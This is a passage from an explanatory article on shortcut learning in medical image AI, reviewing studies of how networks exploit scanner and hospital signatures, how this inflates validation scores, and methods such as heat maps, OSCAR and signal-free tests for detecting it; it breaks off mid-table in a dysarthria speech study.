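The correction removed most of the visible artefacts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the images' statistical dependence on the unit fell from 0.440 to 0.189, while their dependence on the diagnosis barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.043. The correction had therefore removed little information about the disease, but the images still depended more than four times as strongly on the unit as on the diagnosis.

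A device probe, a network trained to identify which unit produced an image, still had an AUROC of 1.0 on the corrected images. With all six wavelengths, cropping to a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, only lowered the AUROC to 0.98. With a single wavelength, the same patch gave 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.85). The remaining device signature was therefore spread through the tissue, not confined to the streaks above the skin.

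### Training at nine levels of correlation

Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect the disease in the corrected images. They made training sets at nine levels of phi, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Every set contained 96 people, 48 from each unit and 48 from each diagnostic group, so only the pairing of unit and diagnosis varied. At a phi of −0.5, for example, 36 patients and 12 healthy people came from unit 2, and 12 patients and 36 healthy people came from unit 1. For each level, the researchers trained five networks on different random selections and averaged their predictions.

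They needed only one test set, with 16 people for each combination of unit and diagnosis. After measuring sensitivity and specificity on each unit separately, they calculated what the overall figures would be at any phi:

sensitivity = (1 + phi)/2 × sensitivity on unit 1 + (1 − phi)/2 × sensitivity on unit 2

For instance, if sensitivity were 90% on unit 1 and 50% on unit 2, overall sensitivity would be 80% at a phi of 0.5 and 60% at −0.5. The formula for specificity swaps the two weights. This method shows how a model would perform under links that are absent from the test data, provided that the people in each subgroup are typical of those the model will be used on.

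Networks trained at a phi of 0 performed about equally well at every test phi. Those trained at −0.5 did well only when the test phi was −0.5 or lower, and their AUROC declined steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. Their specificity was 0.50 higher on unit 1 than on unit 2 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.75), and their sensitivity was 0.31 lower (0.00 to 0.62). They tended to call people healthy on unit 1, which had recorded mostly healthy people. Bias was already evident at a training phi of 0.25 in either direction and grew with the strength of the link, until at −1 and 1 the unit alone determined the answer.

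The best possible predictor would also treat the two units differently. The calculation above used an AUROC of about 0.77, which matches Bender and colleagues' disease networks. At a phi of 0.5 in either direction, the best predictor's sensitivity and specificity would each differ by 0.64 between the units (94.2% minus 29.8%). At 0.25, they would differ by 0.33. The networks' gaps at −0.5 were smaller, at 0.50 and 0.31. The experiment is strong evidence that networks rely on the unit. Bender and colleagues describe this as overreliance, but the experiment does not establish that the networks relied on the unit more than their training data justified.

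The researchers also mapped which parts of the image most influenced each prediction. Networks trained at a phi of 0 relied mainly on the central tissue, where signs of the disease are expected. As the link grew stronger, the influential areas shifted towards the edges and the region above the skin, which contain no evidence of disease. At a phi of −1, the maps showed an arc that matched the interference from unit 1, so the correction had evidently not removed all of it.

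The networks' internal features changed too. In the early layers, they depended more on the unit than on the diagnosis at every training phi. When the link was weak, the dependence on the unit faded in later layers and fell below the dependence on the diagnosis. When the link was strong, the dependence on the unit grew from layer to layer. In the last layer, it exceeded the dependence on the diagnosis when phi was above 0.25 or below −0.25.

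These measurements distinguish encoding the device from relying on it. A model encodes the device if its internal features can be used to identify which device made the image, and it relies on the device if its predictions change with it. The networks trained at a phi of 0 encoded the unit in their early and middle layers, but their accuracy did not differ noticeably between units. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large pretrained models, warns that finding scanner information in a model's features does not by itself demonstrate a shortcut. It recommends changing the suspected cue while keeping the clinical content fixed, then checking whether the predictions change.

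The study may exaggerate how much machines of the same version differ, because Units 1 and 2 were different versions of the product, one with European CE certification and one without. Each test subgroup had only 16 people, so one person changes a subgroup's accuracy by about six percentage points, which explains the wide confidence intervals. The images came from three clinical studies, so procedures might also have differed between the units. The researchers used only one method of constructing images from the ultrasound signals, but they found the same pattern when they repeated the experiments with a second type of network, a transformer.

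### A preference for easy features

The best predictor weighs evidence only by how informative it is. Neural networks also favour features that are easy to learn, so they could rely on device noise more than they should.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested this preference with images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. The researchers then shuffled one half at a time among the test images. Networks did no better than guessing when the digits were shuffled, but shuffling the photographs had no effect. The networks had relied only on the digits, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone.

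In that experiment, ignoring the photographs did not reduce accuracy while the digits remained reliable. A second experiment showed that the preference can lower accuracy even on data like the training set. The researchers generated points described by 50 numbers. A single cut-off on the first number predicted the class with 95% accuracy. Each of the other numbers predicted it perfectly, but through a harder rule, because the two classes alternated in seven bands along the scale. Networks trained without the first number learned the harder rule and reached 100% accuracy, while those trained with it used only that number and stayed at about 95%.

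The researchers built these datasets to have one clearly simple feature and other, clearly complex ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the earlier evidence relied on such partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They gave a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues call a feature simple if few straight cuts through the raw data are needed to separate the classes, and a device signature does not always meet that definition. An overall brightness difference needs only one cut, but a difference in noise level needs a more complicated boundary because noise raises some pixels and lowers others. Convolutional networks can still measure noise levels easily.

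Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied ease of learning separately from usefulness. They call how well a feature predicts the label its predictivity, and how easily a network can extract it its availability. Their artificial data contained a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right at most 90% of the time. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its size in the input. To measure excess reliance, they compared each network with the best possible classifier:

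shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance on it

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was large enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. Linear models had almost none of this bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it, and deeper networks had more.

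The researchers also derived a rule for a simplified network. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's size and μ is its average distance from the midpoint between the classes. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. By this rule, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time outweighs a core feature that is right 90% of the time if the shortcut is more than about 1.24 times as large. The derivation uses several approximations and shows only which feature the network favors, not how strongly a trained network would favor it.

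The preference also appeared when the researchers trained networks to classify photographs of birds against land or water. They varied how often the background matched the bird, and found that the networks were much more sensitive to the background than the best classifier for the same proportions. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds whose background didn't match.

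A device signature often covers the whole image, as a background does, while a tumour may occupy a small part of it. This should make the signature more available, but the signature can also be very faint. These experiments varied the size of clearly visible features, so they do not settle which effect is stronger.

*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) compared a device trait with patient traits more directly, using breast MRI scans from one hospital. It trained networks to recognise image slices that contained a tumour. In one dataset, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. In other datasets, the study linked tumours just as completely to the patient's ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery.

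| Trait linked to tumours | Accuracy with the link | Accuracy on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Menopausal status | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Type of surgery | 70–75% | 74–77% |

Networks trained without any deliberate link scored between 77% and 82% on ordinary test data. The traits were all equally useful for predicting the label, so the difference probably arose because field strength was much easier for the networks to detect, although the researchers could not tell 1.5-tesla from 3-tesla images by eye. When they repeated the field-strength experiment ten times with different patients, accuracy on ordinary data was always close to 50%. This does not prove excess reliance, because even the best predictor does not need information from the tumour when the link is perfect.

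### Faint noise that displaces image content

The clearest evidence that a network can learn faint noise instead of the picture comes from research on stopping companies from training models on people's online photographs without permission. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) tried to do this by adding noise that people cannot see. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

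In one experiment, researchers drew a random pattern for each class and added it to every training photograph in that class, so all the cats had one pattern and all the ships another. The networks at first learned to recognise the objects. After about 15 passes through the training data, their accuracy on clean photographs collapsed as they came to depend on the patterns. Stopping the training at that point avoided most of the damage. Random noise that differed from photograph to photograph did no such harm, so the damage came from the link between noise and class.

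The researchers then designed patterns specifically to make the training photographs easy to classify. These patterns worked from the start of training and reduced accuracy on clean photographs from 95% to 16%. Random guessing would give 10%.

This happens partly because, in standard training, each example changes the network in proportion to its error, the difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. If a pattern already lets the network give the right class a probability of 0.99, the error is only 0.01, and the network learns little about the object from that example. When the device only partly predicts the class, the network has more left to learn. At a phi of 0.5, the device alone justifies a probability of only 0.75, so the error is 0.25 on images that fit the link and 0.75 on those that do not.

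In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked what such protective noise has in common. They found that a linear model, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, could sort the noise from four published attacks by class with more than 90% accuracy, compared with only 49.9% for the clean photographs. They then generated easily separable noise at random, without designing it for any network. Adding this noise to the training photographs at an average strength of about 6 grey levels reduced a network's accuracy on clean photographs from 94.7% to 13.5%.

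They also added noise to only one of the ten classes, which resembles a dataset where one group of patients came from a single clinic. Accuracy fell to 2.7% on that class but stayed at 94.7% on the other nine, so overall accuracy would have hidden most of the problem.

Yu and colleagues built the noise from blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. When they gave each pixel its own independent value instead, the effect largely disappeared, because they randomly cropped and flipped the photographs during training. Cropping and flipping should also weaken a sensor's fixed pattern as a shortcut, but should have less effect on colour casts or noise levels.

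Real signatures can also be much weaker than this artificial noise. The camera pattern in the earlier calculation had a strength of 0.64 grey levels, about a ninth of the strength used here. However, CIFAR-10 photographs have only 32 by 32 pixels, and larger images contain more evidence of a signature. These experiments did not test whether a network learns to combine that evidence as readily as it learned to use the stronger noise.

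Both studies also used noise that matched the class perfectly. When Huang and colleagues left 20% of the training photographs clean, accuracy on clean photographs recovered to 87%. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 84%, so the noisy 80% had taught the networks little about the objects. The recovery is less reassuring for medical data, because a scanner's signature is present in every image it makes. The researchers tested on photographs without noise, so the result does not show how the networks would respond to noise that pointed to the wrong class.

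### How strong the link has to be

In the photoacoustic study, bias grew gradually as the link between device and diagnosis strengthened. The results were less regular in an experiment with chest X-rays. In *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel combined X-rays of children from a hospital in Guangzhou, China, with X-rays of adults from a US collection. They trained networks to detect pneumonia, varying the link between diagnosis and source across four conditions. In the "total" condition, all the pneumonia images came from one source and all the healthy ones from the other (phi = 1). The split was 95 to 5 in the "strong" condition (phi of about 0.9) and 85 to 15 in the "light" condition (about 0.7), and the "balanced" condition had no link. They ran each unbalanced condition in both directions and tested every network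 on balanced data.

The sources differ in the patients' age and country as well as in their machines, so this test can't isolate the effect of the devices, but it shows how networks respond to stronger and weaker links between source and diagnosis. The AUROCs below measure how well the networks separate sick from healthy people within the same age group, with a range where the two directions differed.

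| Link | AUROC among children | AUROC among adults |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Light | 0.99 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.68–0.70 |
| Total | 0.77–0.81 | 0.54–0.56 |

The networks' performance on children barely changed until the link was total. On adults, their AUROC declined throughout, and the share of pneumonia cases they detected collapsed much sooner. They detected 75% of adult cases after balanced training, but only 4% in the light condition, when few of the adults in the training data had pneumonia.

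Much of this irregular pattern matches the best-predictor calculation. The disease was easy to recognise in the children's images but hard in the adults', so the source should matter far more for adults. For each age group, the next table gives the accuracy on the class that was rare in training, averaged over the two directions. The calculated figures come from adding the evidence as before, using the AUROCs from balanced training.

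| Link | Children, observed | Children, calculated | Adults, observed | Adults, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 92% | 95% | 71% | 70% |
| Light | 86% | 86% | 14% | 13% |
| Strong | 73% | 76% | 2% | 1% |
| Total | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The match is close, although averaging hides differences between the two directions. In the light condition, the adult figures were 4% for pneumonia and 23% for healthy people. Even so, a smooth rule for combining evidence can produce what looks like a sudden failure in one group and resilience in another, so no single value of phi is safe for every task.

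The calculation doesn't explain the falling AUROC among adults. All the adult images came from one source, so evidence from the source would add the same amount to every adult's score and leave their order unchanged. The best possible predictor would keep an AUROC of 0.77 unless the link were total. The networks must therefore have learned less about what pneumonia looks like in adults as the link grew stronger. They may have learned to recognize the source instead of the disease, as the networks trained on photographs learned the artificial noise instead of the objects, or they may have had too few adult examples of the rare class. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

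It also tested no phi values between 0 and about 0.7, a range that covers many real datasets. For a task as hard as the adult one, the calculated accuracy on the rare class is 51% at a phi of 0.25 and 30% at a phi of 0.5, compared with 70% without a link. The photoacoustic results support the idea that harm begins at such modest levels. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) also found that reliance on a shortcut depended on the strength of the link, using one dataset of handwritten digits and two of medical images. Its shortcuts included the thickness of the handwriting and the patient's sex, so the pattern is not limited to devices.

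## Why ordinary validation and inspection miss it

As the invented dataset showed, a model that recognises the machine also scores well on a randomly chosen test set, because the device-label correlation is about the same there. The journal version of the pneumonia study described earlier, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), reports how a network trained on X-rays from both hospitals performed on different test images:

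| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana University's patient network, absent from training | 0.815 |

The pooled score is much higher than the score at either hospital because it also counts pairs of X-rays from different hospitals. Going by the reported rates, about 74% of the pairs in the pooled test set compare a Mount Sinai X-ray with pneumonia to an NIH X-ray without it. The network ranked only 73% to 81% of pairs from a single hospital correctly, but to reach 0.931 overall, it must have ranked at least 97% of that 74% correctly. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank nearly all of them correctly, though Mount Sinai's cases may also have been more severe.

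The network did about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai, though the Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 of those X-rays were positive. In Indiana, it lost the advantage of telling the two training hospitals apart. Scoring each training hospital separately would have shown that advantage without any outside data.

### Balanced classes and missing records

Developers often balance the classes by dropping examples of the common class or giving more weight to the rare one, but this doesn't break the link between machine and label. The invented dataset has 500 people in each class and 500 on each scanner, yet its phi is 0.5 because each class is split very unevenly between the scanners.

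Balancing the classes can even raise phi. In the pooled chest X-rays, 91% of the positive images but only 20% of the negative ones came from Mount Sinai. If a developer repeated positive images until the classes were equal, those percentages would stay the same and phi would rise from 0.49 to 0.72. Ranking the images by hospital alone would still give an AUROC of about 0.86, because that score depends only on the two percentages.

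Zech and colleagues tested the effect of the joint distribution of hospital and pneumonia with five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on both hospitals pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
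| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Every uneven split raised the pooled score and lowered the Indiana score. The Indiana scores have wide margins of error (0.55 to 0.73 for the first row), so their exact order means little. Phi was only about 0.22 in the most extreme sets because positives were rare everywhere, so a developer who looked at phi alone could easily have dismissed the problem.

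Checking the joint distribution requires a record of which machine made each image. Hospitals usually store scans as DICOM files, whose headers can list the manufacturer, model and settings. Converting the scans to ordinary image files discards the header but leaves the device signature in the pixels. Some datasets also hide the manufacturer deliberately. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used seven public datasets that recorded the manufacturer, but one, from a Brazilian hospital, identified manufacturers only by number. Even a manufacturer's name may not be specific enough, because the photoacoustic study found that two units of the same product can leave different signatures.

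### COVID-19 chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so many combined a small collection of positive images with a large existing collection of negative ones. In such a dataset, source and diagnosis are perfectly correlated (phi = 1). *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) identifies shortcut learning as a major reason why the field still lacked clinically usable models a year into the pandemic.

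In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) took positive and negative images from different sources, as was common. The 408 positive images came from an online collection of figures in scientific papers and pictures from websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. The researchers kept each patient's images on one side of the split, as good practice requires. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

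The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because one team had published both classes from one region. These networks also scored well on their own test images and poorly on images from elsewhere. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on outside data, so the network's size did not explain it. Some Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs of disease, which could have made the outside test unfairly hard, but the drop persisted when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

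Some of the cues were plain to see. The sources used different markers to label the left and right sides of the body, and patients' shoulders sat higher in the positive images. Swapping the markers between one negative and one positive X-ray multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million and divided the positive image's odds by about 280. At most four of 1,000 random patch swaps had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. These are single examples, but they are direct evidence of reliance on the cues because they come from changing a suspected cue and measuring the effect on the prediction.

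A developer can mask a marker or crop out the shoulders, but contrast and sharpness are harder to deal with because they vary with the X-ray equipment and software and also affect how disease looks. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect these differences. They randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays from a Boston hospital into two groups, altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, and trained the networks to tell the groups apart. Because neither group contained disease, the networks could learn only the alteration.

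They then tested these networks on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and period. The networks separated the two classes with AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.56, so they were not detecting COVID-19 itself. When the researchers added the alteration to one class, the AUROC rose to 1.00.

On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the sharpness network separated positive from negative images with an AUROC of 0.84 and the contrast network with 0.81. On three datasets curated by medical professionals, the figures were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues also trained COVID-19 classifiers on COVIDx and on the Henry Ford images:

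| Training data | Own test set | Wisconsin | Spain | Multi-centre US collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Anyone choosing between these classifiers by each one's score on its own test set would have picked the worse one. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the COVIDx classifier's score came from contrast and sharpness, since COVIDx may contain other shortcuts.

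The Spanish images in this table came from the same public project as DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positives. Zhang and colleagues used negatives collected in the same 11 hospitals over the same months, and found no contrast or sharpness shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues used negatives from an older, single-hospital collection, and their networks failed elsewhere. Whether a hospital's positive images are safe to train on can therefore depend on where the negative images come from.

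Overall accuracy can also hide a failure on part of the test set. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 classifier built on a large pretrained network had an accuracy of 88.6%, with both classes counted equally. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the people without COVID-19 in the online collection.

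### Predicting beer from a knee

A score above chance on new images does not prove that the images contain a biological sign of what the model predicts. Hill, Koback and Schilling tested this inference with deliberately absurd questions. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how they trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US research project, to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans.

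ZME Science reports 73% accuracy for beer and 63% for beans. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many people abstained, since always giving the more common answer can also score well. However, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers say the results were not "mere chance".

Where people had their X-rays taken is a more likely explanation than anything in the knee. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), identified the clinical centre from the X-ray with over 95% accuracy and found that patients differed considerably between centres. If people at one centre drink less beer, recognising that centre helps a network predict who abstains. The networks in the beer study could also predict sex and race, which may be related to diet, so the result can't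 be attributed to equipment alone.

Removing the suspected cues helped only slightly. Hill said that when the researchers prevented a network from learning one cue, it learned another it had previously ignored. The networks could even learn the year of the X-ray. A score that holds up after researchers remove one known cue is therefore weak evidence that the score reflects biology.

### What a drop on another scanner proves

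Testing on images from another scanner is a stricter check than a random split, but a drop in the score can have more than one cause. Guo and colleagues measured such drops in their seven MRI, CT and X-ray datasets. They divided each dataset into two groups by scanner manufacturer, trained a network on each group, and tested each network on both groups, repeating the whole process ten times. On average, the AUROC was lower on the group the network had not been trained on, by 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT.

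The researchers attribute this order to CT being more standardised. The evidence for that is thin, since the X-ray figure comes from one dataset and the MRI figure from two. A single result also dominates the MRI average. The score of a network trained to find prostate tumours on Siemens scans fell from 0.791 to 0.505, no better than guessing, on scans from other manufacturers. Without that result, the average MRI drop would be 0.034, close to the CT figure.

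The prostate network could not have used the manufacturer as a shortcut, because all its training images came from Siemens scanners. It may have learned signs of cancer that looked different on other machines. Differences between patients could also have contributed, since the scans came from three Dutch centres. A score can also fall on other data from the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 classifier's AUROC was 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a partly overlapping period.

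A score that holds up on new data doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the shortcut may also work on that data. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in patient positioning between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so some of the networks' remaining performance in Spain could have come from positioning. Zech and colleagues point out that hospitals tend to use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. A network that associated portable machines with pneumonia might do well at many hospitals while giving doctors little new information.

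To tell whether a model does worse on outside images because they are unfamiliar or because it learned a shortcut, researchers can train a second model on data without the link and test both on the same outside images. The five pneumonia sets allow this comparison. The network trained on equal pneumonia rates scored 0.739 on the pooled hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana, so the Indiana images were not especially hard for it. The network trained on the most uneven split, with more cases at Mount Sinai, scored 0.899 on the pooled hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The link between hospital and disease can explain this larger drop, but unfamiliar images can't, because both networks had trained on the same two hospitals and neither had seen Indiana.

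### Heat maps

Many developers also inspect a trained network with a heat map, which colours each part of an image by its influence on the prediction. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called expected gradients. It blends a reference image into the real one in small steps and measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way:

importance of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − rᵢ) × (change in output per unit change in pixel i)

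Here, xᵢ is the pixel's value in the real image and rᵢ is its value in the reference. The average covers many references and many stages of the blend. The maps highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the X-rays, and the researchers used them to identify the markers and shoulders they later moved.

Maps of pixel importance work well for cues that occupy a small area. The importances of all the pixels add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its average output for the reference images, so each cue's influence is divided among the pixels it covers. Suppose a 20 by 20 pixel marker and a texture that fills a 224 by 224 image contribute equally to a prediction. The marker covers 400 pixels and the texture covers 50,176, so the marker contributes about 125 times as much importance per pixel on average, and it stands out on the map while the texture looks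 like a faint background.

Processing can remove even that background. Zech and colleagues subtracted each map's average value so that the metal tokens would stand out from the many other regions that also indicated the correct hospital. This removed the evidence that was spread evenly over the image. Maps can still reveal part of a device signature when it has a distinct shape, like the arc of interference in the photoacoustic study.

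A heat map shows which pixels influenced a network, but not which property of those pixels mattered. If a network responds to the sharpness of the lungs, the map highlights the lungs, just as it would if the network had found pneumonia. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021) describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which the heat maps agreed with the areas radiologists consider important, yet they still found signs of dataset bias. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) describes the heat maps from the networks that predicted bean-eating as spurious.

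Researchers disagree about how much to rely on explanation methods. DeGrave and colleagues argue that hospitals should not use a model until someone has examined it with them. Zhang and colleagues object that these methods cannot find contrast and sharpness shortcuts in a dataset before training, and cite evidence that they may not explain why a model fails elsewhere. That objection is strong for device signatures. A map can provide useful evidence of a problem by highlighting a marker, but one that highlights the lungs does not prove that the network has learned the disease.

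### Comparing heat maps across models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that compares the heat maps of three models instead of judging them by eye. The models are the one under audit, a baseline trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. For each model, OSCAR divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by average importance, and takes each region's median rank over the test set to produce a single ranking.

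The method then measures how closely the audited model's ranking follows the attribute model's, after allowing for what both share with the baseline:

partial correlation = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)]

T is the audited model, A the attribute model and B the baseline, and each r is the correlation between two rankings. For example, if r_TA is 0.8, r_TB is 0.5 and r_AB is 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.6/0.79, or about 0.76, so the baseline would explain little of the similarity between the audited model and the attribute model.

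In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 chest X-rays in which the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis 99.5% of the time. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the image. It fell towards zero as they added images that broke the link between sex and diagnosis. In photographs of faces, where the networks had to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, it became negative. The researchers suggest that the correlation becomes negative when a cue is confined to a few places, such as the lower face, and that a decline towards zero indicates a cue spread across the image.

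The experiments also distinguished between the information a network encodes and the information it relies on. For one type of network, a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the X-ray network's features almost equally well whether sex and diagnosis were strongly linked (AUROC 0.92) or not linked (0.91), but the partial correlation was much higher when the link was strong.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on sex and gender, not devices. To apply it to scanners, an auditor would need to know which scanner made each image and have enough balanced data to train the baseline. The images must also be roughly aligned, so that a region covers the same anatomy in each one. OSCAR could still miss a device signature that is equally strong across the image, because the regions would then have no meaningful order.

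### A defect detector that depended on fine grain

Breaking a prediction down by spatial frequency as well as by pixel can expose a dependence on texture. Kauffmann and colleagues did this for a system that looks for manufacturing defects in photographs of products. Its training pictures show only faultless products, and it gives a new picture a score based on its squared distance from the most similar training pictures. For a new picture x and a training picture u, that distance can be written in two ways:

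Σᵢ (xᵢ − uᵢ)² = Σₖ cₖ²

The left side adds up the differences at every pixel. The right side adds up the strength, cₖ, of every spatial frequency in the difference between the pictures, from broad shading to fine grain. The two sums are equal because the discrete cosine transform, which converts pixels into frequencies, preserves squared distances. The researchers extended this idea to show which frequencies mattered at which pixels, without changing the detector's predictions.

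The pixel maps mostly highlighted real defects, which would have reassured most inspectors. But they also showed that part of the score came from the background, and the joint breakdown showed that this part came mainly from high frequencies, or fine grain.

The researchers then changed the software that shrank the photographs. The original method kept selected pixels and discarded the rest, which preserves grain. The new method averaged neighbouring pixels, which smooths grain away (averaging 16 pixels reduces independent noise to a quarter). The pictures improved, but the detector missed 26% of defective products, up from 4%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The score the detector gave each picture had dropped with the loss of grain, so more defective products fell below the threshold for an alarm.

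A test set prepared with the original software could not reveal the detector's failure, though the detector had not strictly learned a shortcut. All its training pictures belonged to one class, so no device could predict the label. The score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85.

Blurring the detector's input largely solved the problem, with F1 scores of 0.94 on the original pictures and 0.93 after the software change. Blurring suits defects that remain visible without the finest detail, but in a medical scan it could erase signs of disease that appear only as fine texture.

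## Testing with the signal taken out

A signal-free test trains a classifier only on the part of the data that should hold no information about the label. This might be the silence between words in a speech recording, or the background of a photograph with the centre masked. If the classifier can still separate patients from healthy people, the two groups' data probably differ in some way unrelated to the illness.

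The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a region that the illness should not affect.
2. Cut that region out of every recording by the same rule and discard the rest.
3. Split the data by person, so that nobody has recordings in both the training set and the test set. Otherwise the classifier can succeed by recognising a person or a recording session.
4. Train and test a classifier on the region alone.
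5. Compare its score with chance and with the score on full recordings.

As with the knee X-rays, a model that always gives the more common answer can score well above 50%. Small test sets need more caution, because guessing by coin flip for 15 people will often score 13 percentage points above or below 50%.

In the invented dataset, a classifier given only the blank corners of the scans could reach 75% accuracy by recognising the scanner. Accuracy on the corners can also be used to calculate a minimum for phi, the correlation between machine and class. If two machines each recorded half the people and the classes are equal in size, 90% accuracy implies a phi of at least 0.8, provided that the classifier can learn nothing from the corners except which machine was used.

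### Detecting a speech disorder without speech

Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which brain injury or neurological disease weakens control of the muscles used for speaking. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On Using the UA-Speech and TORGO Databases*, tested two collections that many researchers had used to validate dysarthria detectors. UA-Speech has 15 speakers with cerebral palsy and 13 control speakers. TORGO has 15 speakers, seven of whom have cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Both were meant for developing speech recognisers, which can benefit from varied recording conditions.

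The researchers first estimated the signal-to-noise ratio of each recording in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

In UA-Speech, the average signal-to-noise ratio was 3.7 decibels for control speakers and −7.6 for dysarthric speakers. This 11.3-decibel difference means that noise was about 13 times as strong relative to speech in the dysarthric recordings. In TORGO, the averages were 2.1 and −4.0, a factor of about four. Recordings within each group varied widely, and the absolute values depended on the estimation method, but every method the researchers tried found a considerable difference between the groups. The room may not be the whole cause, since a person with a weak voice has a lower ratio even in the same room.

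Schu and colleagues then used word timings from a speech recogniser to separate speech from non-speech. They trained seven kinds of classifier on each part, holding out one speaker at a time for testing. The table gives the share of speakers each classifier labelled correctly. MFCCs are a compact description of a sound's spectrum, and wav2vec 2.0 is a network pretrained on a large amount of speech. In the "frozen" version, the researchers left that network unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its output.

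| Classifier | UA-Speech, speech | UA-Speech, non-speech | TORGO, speech | TORGO, non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General acoustic features | 81.0% | 84.5% | 60.0% | 82.2% |
| MFCCs | 81.0% | 100% | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Sparsity of the spectrum | 94.0% | 96.4% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Convolutional network | 95.2% | 97.6% | 53.3% | 77.8% |
| Autoencoder network | 98.8% | 100% | 71.1% | 100% |
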